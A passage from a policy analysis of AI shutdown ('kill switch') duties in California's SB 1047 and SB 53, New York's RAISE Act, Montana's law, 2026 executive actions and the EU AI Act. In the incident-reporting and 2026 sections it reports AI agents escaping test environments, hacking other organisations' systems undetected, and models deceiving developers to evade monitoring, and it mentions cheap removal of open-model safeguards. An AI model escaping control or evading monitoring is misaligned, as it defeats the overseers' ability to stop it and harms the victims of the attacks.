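The definition of "full shutdown" also fitted the operators' duty badly. It referred to models and derivatives controlled by "a developer", while the operator had to carry out a full shutdown of a customer's "resources", which are machines. If a court had applied the definition strictly, the operator would have needed the ability to shut down only customers who were themselves developers. This would have excluded businesses that merely ran a downloaded model, and therefore most of the outside copies that the provision seemed to reach. The strict reading is hard to reconcile with the phrase "models under the customer's control",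 which does not mention developers or covered models. A court would more likely have given "shutdown" its ordinary meaning here, but an operator could have made a respectable argument for the strict reading.

The misplaced $10 million condition in the definition of a derivative left gaps among fine-tuned copies. Read literally, the fine-tuning rules sorted them like this:

| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Costing more than $10 million | Costing $10 million or less |
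|---|---|---|
| Under 3×10^25 operations | Derivative | Neither |
| Over 3×10^25 operations | New covered model | Neither |

With cheaper computing, more fine-tuned models would have counted as neither derivatives nor new covered models. At 20 cents per 10^18 operations, a fine-tune of 4×10^25 operations costs $8 million. It uses too much computing for the result to count as a derivative and costs too little for it to count as a new covered model.

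Most commentators read the definition as if the cost condition were not there. Gibson Dunn took derivatives to include copies of a covered model "whether or not they have been modified", and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* counts any fine-tune below 3×10^25 operations as a derivative. Mowshowitz wrote that a fine-tune below either threshold remained the original developer's responsibility. The law firm Covington instead wrote on its blog, Inside Global Tech, that a fine-tuned derivative needed *at least* 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million. The bill's wording was "not exceeding" 3×10^25, and Covington's version would have made fine-tuned derivatives the same as new covered models.

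Mowshowitz's reading best fits the purpose of the $10 million floor, which, according to Calvin, the legislature added to protect people who fine-tune open models. That is a reason to exempt the fine-tuner, but not to excuse the original developer from stopping a customer's version that runs on the developer's own servers.

### An example with two fine-tuners

Suppose a developer trains a model with $150 million worth of computing power and releases the weights openly. Company A fine-tunes the model with 4×10^25 operations, at a cost of $12 million. Company B fine-tunes it for $1 million. At Company A's price of 30 cents per 10^18 operations, the original model took about 5×10^26 operations and Company B's fine-tuning took about 3×10^24. The original is therefore a covered model.

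The original developer must be able to stop the copies it runs on its own or rented machines. It has no duty to stop downloaded copies, including company A's and company B's versions.

Company A has made a new covered model and is its developer. Before it starts fine-tuning, it must be able to shut down the training run, the finished model and any derivatives it controls. If it releases the weights openly, it has no duty to shut down downloaded copies. Company B has no duty because it is not a developer.

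| Copy | Developer that must be able to stop it | Must a cluster operator be able to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original, on the original developer's own machines | Original developer | No |
| Original, on a large cluster the developer rents | Original developer | Yes, if the developer's use passes the limit |
| Original, downloaded by a small user | None | No |
| Company A's model, on a large rented cluster | Company A | Yes, if $10 million of fine-tuning is enough to pass the limit |
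| Company A's model, downloaded by a small user | None | No |
| Company B's version, on its own machines | None | No |
| Company B's version, on a large rented cluster | None | Only if company B's use grows past the limit |

If company B's product became popular enough, its cloud company would have to be able to shut it down, though company B still would not have to. If company B did its fine-tuning through the original developer's hosted service, its version would be on the developer's machines. The developer would then probably have to be able to shut that version down, provided a court overlooked the misplaced $10 million condition.

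Company A's possible fine is harder to work out because the bill did not specify which training costs count. If the company had no shutdown capability and harm followed, the maximum for a first violation would be 10 percent of the cost of training "the covered model". That is $1.2 million if only company A's own fine-tuning counts, and $16.2 million if the original training counts too.

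## The open-source objection and the replies to it

Critics of SB 1047 argued that its shutdown duty would amount to a ban on the open release of large AI models. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them all, as the bill's supporters also accepted. A developer legally required to be able to stop every copy could therefore comply only by keeping its weights private. That reasoning is sound if the duty covers downloaded copies. Most of the prominent critics wrote in a two-month period when the bill's wording gave them some reason to think it did.

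### The claim that the duty was a ban

Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young startups, warned lawmakers in a June 2024 letter that the shutdown and safety-testing requirements "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". More than 130 startup founders signed the letter, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). It isn't clear which version of the bill they had read. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) covered the letter on 24 June, four days after the Assembly had limited the shutdown of derivatives to those "controlled by a developer".

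Wiener (2024) answered on 1 July in a letter to Y Combinator and to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that also opposed the bill. He called the phrase "kill switch" misleading and wrote that the duty applied only to models within the developer's control. He added that he had always intended this and that the June amendment had made it "crystal clear".

The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, disputed that on 2 August, citing the bill's wording. The June definition of a full shutdown listed "a covered model" without any limit, and only the separate item on derivatives mentioned control (a16z, 2024). Ramaswamy concluded that developers would have to be able to shut down every covered model, whether or not they controlled it. He was right about the wording of the covered-model item, but he did not address the definition of a derivative, which arguably included downloaded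 copies and so limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled.

The two best-known statements of the objection followed within five days. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune on 6 August that every model above a certain size would need a kill switch and that this would "devastate the open-source community" (*'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, 2024). The next day, Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that developers would have to be able to turn off their systems at any time (Lofgren, 2024). Neither cited the wording that Ramaswamy relied on.

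Wiener (2024) told Lofgren on 11 August that she had described the provision inaccurately. He wrote that the bill clearly ended a developer's responsibility for shutdown once it had open-sourced a model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave Li much the same answer. Both replies fairly described what the drafters wanted, but neither explained why the item "a covered model" was not limited to what the developer controlled, when the item below it was.

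The think tank Brookings reviewed the dispute in late September, when the bill was on Newsom's desk. Its *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) accused opponents of misstating several provisions, but called Li's claim about the kill switch "more ambiguous". It counted against her that she had written after the June amendment limited the duty for derivatives, but the unqualified "a covered model" seemed to include models that a developer had already released. That verdict is reasonable for the June text. However, Brookings was too generous to the earlier versions in saying that they had unambiguously required developer control, because the February definition left that open to argument.

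Some of the bill's defenders treated the objection as dishonest. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely called a16z's claim about shutdown misleading and quoted Wiener's statement that the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives they no longer controlled. But Wiener's letter introduced that statement with "we believe", so he was giving his own reading of an uncertain text, which Lovely presented as settled fact.

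The August amendments added the missing limit. From then on, the claim that developers would have to recall downloaded weights was wrong.

### Products built on a model that someone can switch off

Li and Lofgren also worried about the people who build on open models. Li argued that programmers would hesitate to write code if the programs they downloaded might later be deleted, and that university researchers would suffer most because they have little computing power. Lofgren thought that no entrepreneur would build a product around a system whose developer could "pull the plug at any time".

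This objection is consistent with the first if the duty changes what developers release. A startup has nothing to fear if nobody can recall the weights it has already downloaded, but a company that must be able to stop every copy might offer its model only inside software that requests permission from the company's server each time it runs. Builders could still download the model, but they would need the developer's continued consent to run it. a16z also worried that hackers could exploit such a switch as easily as regulators could use it, much as they can exploit a backdoor in encryption.

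The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered this objection in its June analysis, telling the open-source community to "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". A switch in the developer's own hardware would leave the downloaded file unchanged. A switch inside the download would not have worked well, because people could run the weights with different software that requires no permission.

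The fear of losing a model applies more to hosted models than to open ones. A startup that sends its customers' questions to another company's data centre can lose the service overnight, with or without a shutdown law. Many startups accepted that risk, so Lofgren's "no entrepreneur" was too strong, but others chose open models to avoid it.

a16z had a more specific version of this fear. If a court ordered a shutdown or deletion, as the June text allowed, businesses that relied on the model might suddenly lose access. Such an order would have cut off customers of the developer's hosted service, while a business running downloaded weights on its own machines could have carried on. In this respect the bill gave builders a reason to prefer open models. Wiener had said something similar about developers in May, when he wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the shutdown provision was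 friendlier to open-source developers than to closed ones.

### Deciding before a court has ruled

Developers must decide whether to release a model long before any court interprets the law. a16z argued that lawsuits might eventually settle what the bill meant, but that uncertainty would discourage developers in the meantime. Y Combinator's letter predicted that the bill's terms would become "fodder for judges". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Meta, the largest American developer of open models, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of a mandate to meet standards that did not exist.

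Uncertainty is a bigger problem for open releases than for hosted models because nobody can undo an open release. Suppose one developer hosts its model and another releases its weights, and both assume that the duty covers only the copies they control. If a court later decides that it covers all copies, the first can build whatever switch it lacks and comply within weeks, but the second can never comply. Even if its lawyers put the chance of that ruling at 5 percent, the second developer may prefer to keep its next model private. Much of the harm would fall on startups that build on open models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* described this as the opponents' ultimate fear.

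Wiener replied that he had tried to make the language tight and had spent months asking both investment firms for better wording. In a letter a month later, Ramaswamy identified a gap in the definition of full shutdown but did not suggest how to fill it. The legislature filled it that August by adding four words, "controlled by a developer".

There is also a partial answer in a16z's own explanation that judges interpret an ambiguous statute by looking at its context, purpose and legislative history. This bill's history included the Assembly committee's statement that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control", and a court would very probably have followed it. But that prospect would have reassured a company deciding whether to release a model that had cost $100 million to train less than it would have reassured one already in court.

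a16z overstated the uncertainty when it argued that nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered, and that in practice every developer would therefore have to build a kill switch. A covered model had to cost more than $100 million in computing power, and a startup planning a $5 million training run knows that it will not come close. Only companies planning runs near the threshold faced this problem, and they could afford to prepare for it.

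### Which complaints the amendments answered

In his August reply to Lofgren, Wiener said he had made several substantial changes in direct response to the open-source community. There is good evidence of this for the June amendments, but the evidence for the August ones is mixed.

Before the 5 June version, Wiener told a town hall that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession, and that developers would not be liable for a model someone else had significantly fine-tuned. He promised amendments to clarify both points, as Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reported, and the 5 June version changed the wording on both. Bloomberg Law also reported that he had promised changes to placate open-source critics. This sequence is fairly strong evidence that the open-source objection led to the amendments.

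The link is even clearer for 20 June. The Assembly committee wrote that the shutdown requirement had been "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". It then quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which said developers might be liable for uses they could not control and called the 5 June exclusions "altogether insufficient". The committee described its new definition straight after the quotation. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. However, the quoted complaint came from a business lobby, not a developer of open models.

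The reason for the August change is harder to judge. Ramaswamy objected to the unlimited "a covered model" on 2 August, and the legislature limited it later that month, but this timing is the only evidence that a16z's letter prompted the change. Calvin's overview of the August amendments, written for one of the bill's sponsors, has a section on open source that does not mention the change. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported Wiener's view that amendments limiting key requirements to models "controlled by the developer" reflected open-source concerns. But the idea of control had already entered the definition in June, so his view does not show what prompted the August change.

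The purpose of the $10 million floor for fine-tuning is better documented. Calvin and, according to Carnegie Endowment, Wiener both tied it to open-source concerns. a16z had complained that the bill covered fine-tuning whatever it cost and applied to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. Brookings dismissed this as a misreading of the word "developer". Brookings was right about modifications, because a person who made small changes was not a developer and had no duties. But the June text did set the fine-tuning threshold in operations alone, with no dollar amount.

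The August text also dropped shutdown and deletion from the list of court remedies, which removed another provision that a16z had criticized. Calvin explained that change differently, saying it brought the bill closer to California's existing law on court orders.

### Reasonable care for other people's versions

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three of the best-known organisations in open-source AI, seem to have worried little about shutdown. Their letter to Wiener on 8 August, two days after Li's article appeared, did not mention the shutdown duty. They may have accepted his assurances about it. The letter concentrated on the requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" that neither a covered model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would use it to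 write a ransom note.

A week later the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. The duty still covered derivatives, including copies outside the developer's control, which the shutdown duty did not reach. So a developer that released its weights would not have had to shut down someone else's modified version, but it might have broken the law by making that version possible.

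Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill from the start, set out this objection after the August amendments in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. He noted that the developer's duty included fine-tuned versions made by other people. He added that users could already trick nearly any model into giving dangerous instructions, and that a court would decide afterwards whether the developer had done enough to prevent it. The developer's written safety plan would help its defence but would not decide the case. Ball feared that the result would be close to strict liability, meaning liability for harm however careful the developer had been, and that it would fall hardest on open models.

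The objection is strongest where only safeguards prevent the misuse of a model's dangerous capabilities. Brookings noted that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair a safeguard that fails, but the developer of an open model cannot do this for copies that others hold. A jury might conclude that a careful developer would have kept the weights private. The duty of care could therefore have prevented the open release of such a model, an effect that critics had wrongly expected from the shutdown duty.

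Ball also objected that technical measures against misuse might make a model perform worse, and that the bill did not specify how much performance a developer had to give up. The bill would also have required developers to report to the Attorney General each year on how their precautions might fail. Ball expected that developers of open models would in effect have to write that open weights are less secure, and that officials would later use this against them.

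The final text did give developers some protection. Calvin explained that a developer would be liable only if its model had "materially enabled" the harm. If an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer was not responsible. Ball wrote in his summary that giving precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted as a critical harm, but the definition also required mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The text also did not prescribe strict liability, since courts were to consider the quality of the developer's safety plan and how well the developer had investigated the risks.

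These limits narrowed the objection without removing it. In May, Wiener had committed in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* to protecting open-sourcing "in the vast majority of cases", but he never promised that every open release would be lawful. The exceptions were presumably the models that tests showed to be dangerous.

Members of Congress also changed their objections. On 15 August, Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and six other California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom with concerns about the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that former Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed". After reading the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August. They praised some of the changes and no longer mentioned kill switches. Their remaining complaint was that the bill gave developers an incentive to keep their most capable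 models closed. They added that Californians could download an altered model released in another state. Wiener had already argued that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. That would have covered the large American companies, but not a foreign laboratory with no business in the state.

### How much negligence law already required

Supporters answered the complaint about reasonable care by saying that developers already owed it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cited the state's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Wiener argued that anyone harmed by a model of any size could sue its developer under this rule. Brookings concluded that the bill would discourage the release of open models only to the extent that ordinary law did not already demand similar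 care.

| | Ordinary negligence law | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any model | Covered models and their derivatives |
| Who can sue | Anyone harmed | The Attorney General |
| Duties before any harm | None in particular | Testing, a published safety plan, yearly audits |
| Other people's altered versions | Unsettled | Included expressly |
| Money at stake | Damages | Fines tied to training cost, and damages |

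Wiener described the bill's liability as "profoundly smaller" than what existing law already imposed, but he made it sound narrower than it was. In July he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but until the August amendments the state could also seek penalties for careless safety practices that had not yet harmed anyone. More importantly, the bill would have added to existing liability. The Assembly committee's summary described the bill's duties as cumulative, leaving every existing right to sue in place, so a developer could have faced suits from both the Attorney General and the victims.

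a16z answered that existing liability was much more limited than Wiener suggested. Contracts govern most software, and where a contract applies, courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. This is true, but it does not help much with the harms that SB 1047 was about. A licence binds the person who accepts it. It does not stop the family of someone killed in an attack from suing, because they never agreed to anything. The rule might matter more for a cyberattack that cost businesses $500 million without injuring anybody or damaging property.

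If negligence law does apply, the bill's fines would have added little to the legal risk a developer takes in releasing a model. The maximum first fine on a $150 million training run would have been $15 million, which is 3 percent of the $500 million in damage at which the bill counted a cyberattack as a critical harm. A developer would have had much more to fear from a claim for the damage itself.

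Negligence law may not apply to a model that a stranger has altered and used to commit a crime. A developer could argue in an ordinary lawsuit that the criminal alone was responsible, or that it owed no duty to prevent misuse of a version it had never seen. *An Open Letter to the AI Community* acknowledged that this area of law was "new and unsettled", and Wiener presented the bill as a way of making it clearer. But the bill might also have made the law stricter, because it expressly covered derivatives and so would have taken away much of the second argument in any case the Attorney General brought. If courts were going to reject that argument anyway, the bill changed little for open models beyond requiring tests, plans and audits. If they were going to accept it, the bill created a substantial new risk. Nobody in 2024 could know how courts would rule, so supporters could not show that the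 duty of care added nothing, nor could critics show that it would end open release.

Even under an agreed standard, what counts as reasonable depends on how dangerous the model is. Lofgren accepted that dangerous capabilities might justify restricting open releases, but thought the evidence was against it. She cited a July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. Ball went further, writing that if releasing a powerful model without extensive testing ever became wildly irresponsible, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with it. He did not believe that models had reached that point in August 2024.

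## The case for transparency duties instead: the veto and later state laws

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which made large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents but did not require them to be able to shut a model down. The argument for this approach is that a state should find out what developers know about their models' dangers before deciding what else to require. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* described it as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation, without freezing an economically and scientifically important technology.

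### The veto message

Newsom gave three main reasons for the veto, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted at length in an analysis of SB 53. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. It applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks, and did not account for whether they used it in risky settings or for critical decisions. Newsom also thought the bill lacked a basis in evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

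The veto message did not mention the shutdown duty. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". There is little sign that he misunderstood how far the duty went. On the day of the veto, the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) correctly described the duty as covering models that firms "directly control".

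Newsom's point about small models would, if anything, support a wider shutdown duty, since a dangerous small model needs an off switch as much as a large one does. But a wider duty might achieve less per model, because small models run on cheap equipment and people can easily share them. His point about basic tasks is a weak objection to a shutdown duty, because a developer stops a model the same way whether customers use it to draft emails or to direct ambulances. The consequences of stopping it do depend on the use, but SB 1047 already required developers to consider them.

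The lack of evidence was a better argument for waiting. The committee quoted a warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Bengio, that early measures based on limited evidence may prove useless, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave it too late to act. How much evidence a legislature needs depends partly on how burdensome the measure is. A developer that hosts its own model can already stop the programs that run it. The final bill required only that developers maintain that ability and write down when to use it, which would have been a fairly small burden. A duty to recall downloaded copies would have ended the open release of the largest models, and a governor might reasonably want strong evidence before signing that.

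Newsom's phrase about false security expressed his worry about models too small for the bill to cover. It could also describe a shutdown switch that leaves every downloaded copy running, but he did not make that argument.

The Governor of California (2024) also announced that day that he had signed a separate bill, SB 896, which required the state's Office of Emergency Services to expand its assessment of the threats that generative AI posed to critical infrastructure. The announcement also named Fei-Fei Li, who had warned in August that a kill switch would devastate open-source AI.

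### How the shutdown duty dropped out

Li later led the working group that Newsom set up after the veto, together with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's conclusions in June 2025. The group drew a lesson from the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about the risks of their models, so making them share that knowledge would help officials and outside experts. The group also wanted independent experts to assess the risks, because developers understand their own models imperfectly and disclosure alone would not be enough.

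The tobacco comparison is a good reason to require disclosure, but it applies poorly to shutdown. Disclosure helps smokers because they can quit once they learn the truth about cigarettes, but a developer's risk assessment doesn't give a company the means to stop an AI agent that is attacking its servers.

Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, and the Assembly committee later called it "light-touch" and narrower than SB 1047. The committee did not explain why Wiener had left out the shutdown duty, but the most likely reason is political. Two of SB 53's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047, which suggests that they had adjusted to what Newsom would sign rather than come to oppose shutdown requirements. The bill still had opponents, including the Chamber of Progress, which had mocked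 SB 1047 as speculative fiction.

A shutdown provision returned briefly in 2025. For a hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to an amendment that would have required developers to disclose, in their published safety plans, whether they could fully shut down a model in a critical incident, but would not have required them to have that ability. The committee limited the disclosure requirement to developers that kept control of their models, because open-weight models "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance".

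That reasoning gave "full shutdown" a different meaning from the one in SB 1047's final text, which covered only the copies a developer controlled. Companies commonly run a hosted service and also release the model's weights, so they control some copies but not others. The committee did not explain whether such a company would have had to disclose anything about the copies in its own data centres.

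Even so, the disclosure might have been useful. A developer that had to publish the answer "no" would have faced questions from customers and legislators, and a false "yes" could have broken the bill's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk. But the California Legislature rewrote the bill on 5 September, and the enacted law does not list the ability to shut a model down among the subjects a safety plan must address.

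### What developers must publish under SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike SB 1047, it has no minimum training cost. Most of the publication duties fall on large frontier developers, which BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The July version of the bill set this threshold at $100 million.

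A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it does to reduce them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the developer must review the framework every year and publish changes within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and, every three months, send the Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.

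The internal-use assessments partly fill the gap that SB 1047 left for models that have not been released. Officials should at least hear about a dangerous model, though the law does not require the developer to stop it.

Transparency reports matter most for open releases, because a developer cannot take weights back once it has released them. The July text counted a release as deployment if it let others use, modify or copy a model, so it clearly covered open-weight models. But a developer could publish its report "before or concurrently with" the release, so outsiders might first read about a danger when the weights were already available to download. The same text did not forbid a release that would pose a catastrophic risk, but it called for the developer to explain why it had decided to go ahead.

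### Which incidents count

The opening findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) list loss of control with hacking and biological attacks among the possible catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Loss of control is also one of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services. The law firm ZwillGen notes that this duty applies to all frontier developers, not just the large ones. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases.

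The definition of an incident narrowed as the bill moved through the legislature. According to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a theft of weights or a loss of control by then counted only if it hurt or killed someone.

| Event | July 2025 text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, alters them or takes them | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
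| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | Reportable | Reportable |

The enacted law kept these limits on theft (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025) and on loss of control. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into another company's servers and causes $5 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. The July text would have required the developer to report this as a loss of control. The enacted law would not, although the incident might still count under the heading for models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring.

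SB 1047 required developers to report any theft of weights promptly, but under SB 53 a developer does not have to report a theft until the stolen copy causes an injury. That is a poor rule, because the best chance of finding a stolen file is probably in the first few days, before the thief has passed it on.

SB 53's incident reporting rules cover outside copies better than SB 1047's did, because they apply to incidents "pertaining to" a developer's models without limiting them to copies the developer controls. If someone uses a downloaded copy in an attack that kills a large number of people, the developer must report the attack once it learns of it, even though it could not have stopped the copy. A developer could still argue that a heavily fine-tuned version was no longer its model. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the state can learn of harm caused by a downloaded copy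 even if the developer does not report it.

### What a plan or a report can do about a running model

A published plan can help before an emergency because a large developer must follow its own framework. If the developer promises to shut a model down in certain conditions and then breaks that promise, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Unlike under SB 1047, a developer can comply without promising to shut anything down.

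The penalties are also lower, at up to $1 million per violation instead of a share of the training cost. But the state can seek them without waiting for harm or an imminent threat, which it could not have done under SB 1047.

During an emergency, a report mainly helps people other than the developer. Suppose a hosted model has begun attacking water companies. If the developer reports it within 24 hours, the state can warn other utilities and help them disconnect vulnerable equipment. But the developer can stop the attack at its source much faster than it can file a report. If it refuses to stop the attack, SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to order a shutdown, so officials would need to use another law and probably go to court.

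SB 1047 would seldom have required anyone to be able to stop a downloaded copy, so the choice between shutdown and transparency duties is closer for those copies. A warning may be the most useful thing a developer can provide, because it lets victims defend themselves and cloud companies look for the copy on their machines. The case for transparency is therefore stronger for copies that nobody controls than for hosted models, because a report cannot replace the ability to shut a hosted model down.

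Reports also depend on the developer noticing the incident, since the 15 days begin only at discovery. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom refers to AI agents that had hacked other companies and in some cases went undetected for months. A shutdown duty has the same weakness, because nobody switches off a model they believe is behaving normally. Better monitoring would do more to address undetected incidents than either law.

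The public may learn little from the reports themselves because California's *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law. The exemption protects sensitive security details, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the evidence now supports stronger rules. Helping them make that judgment was one of the main reasons for choosing transparency.

### New York, Montana and the question of who holds the switch

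New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which the state legislature passed in June 2025, took much the same approach. The California Assembly committee compared it with SB 53 the following month. Both bills required safety plans and incident reports, but New York's gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The committee also counted independent audits as a major difference. But its footnote cites an earlier print of the New York bill, so some of these details may not match the version that passed.

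Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline, reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and removed a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the bill's closest equivalent to a duty to stop, and it would have mattered most for open weights because it applied before anyone could download them. Neither the version legislators passed nor the amended act requires a developer to be able to shut down a model.

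Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computing, and several other legislatures have considered similar bills. The act also covers AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power plants. An earlier version would have required deployers to be able to disconnect such a system and return the infrastructure to human control, which is different from a full shutdown requirement. The enacted version instead requires deployers to have a risk management policy.

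The earlier Montana wording placed the shutdown mechanism at the site of the danger. A power company can disconnect an AI system from its plant even if the system runs on downloaded weights that the developer cannot access. Other copies of the model keep running, but without control of that plant. Disconnection would not stop an attacker using a copy elsewhere, so such a requirement could supplement a developer's duty but not replace it.

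### California asks for a kill switch again

By September 2026, Newsom no longer thought transparency was enough. Several AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he revived the idea of a kill switch from the bill he had vetoed. In an executive order of 18 September, he told the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. He asked the agency to consider how feasible and effective it would likely be to require a kill switch for frontier models and have an independent organisation regularly check that it worked.

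The order also asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents, which would cover the recent losses of control. This is fairly good evidence that SB 53's requirement of death or injury was too narrow, but it doesn't show that starting with transparency was wrong. Brookings had presented disclosure as a first step, and a state that adds stronger duties as evidence accumulates is following that approach. However, much of the evidence came from the attacks themselves, so part of the harm from waiting fell on their victims.

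Newsom appointed four outside experts to advise the agency. One of them, Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, named "whether a model can be reliably shut down" as one of the hardest questions in AI safety governance, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). An auditor can answer part of that question by watching a developer stop its own servers, a test that SB 1047 never expressly required, but no similar test could show that the developer can stop copies on machines it doesn't know about.

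The resulting proposals came out on 18 November. They would require companies to have verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, adds that the state's power would apply when companies refused to act. Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut their models down, and the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

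| Measure | Who would have to be able to stop a model | Treatment of outside copies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 amendments | Nobody, but developers had to disclose whether they could | Open-weight models exempt from the disclosure |
| SB 53, as enacted | Nobody | No shutdown rule, but reports can cover them |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Nobody | No shutdown rule |
| Montana, earlier version | Whoever deployed AI to run critical infrastructure, at that facility | Included if the facility used one |
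| Montana, as enacted | Nobody, but deployers need a risk management policy | No shutdown rule |
| California's executive order, September 2026 | Left to the recommendations | Not mentioned |
| California's proposals, November 2026 | Developers, with a power for the state to order a shutdown | Not mentioned in the governor's announcement |

A state order would work against a developer that can stop a model but will not, though it would not reach a downloaded copy unless the state could also give orders to whoever was running the copy or renting out the machines. The governor's announcement refers to companies shutting down "their models", which could lead to the same dispute that SB 1047's drafters spent a summer trying to settle.

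The proposals are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "real shutdown authority", and legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

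## The case for recall by a regulator: the EU rules

The European Union already has a power similar to the one that California officials proposed in November 2026. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, the European Commission can ask a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market or recall it, and can fine a company that refuses. SB 1047 would have left shutdown decisions mostly to the developer, which would have written its own conditions and could have relaxed them. The main reason to give a regulator a say is that a company earns money from its model but bears only part of the harm the model causes, so it may wait too long to act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also wants regulators to check models for themselves. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports him as saying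 that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can run independent evaluations and ultimately recall dangerous models on the EU market.

The Act borrows the idea of recall from EU product-safety law. When a manufacturer recalls a faulty toaster, customers who send it back no longer have it, but a company that returns a model's weights may still have a copy.

### Three provisions on stopping AI

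The Act treats AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A system is something people use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many systems. Two of the three provisions on stopping AI apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components in medical devices, and the third applies to general-purpose models.

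Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, chooses the overseer. As in the earlier Montana wording, the switch is located where the system is used, so it works even if the system runs on downloaded weights.

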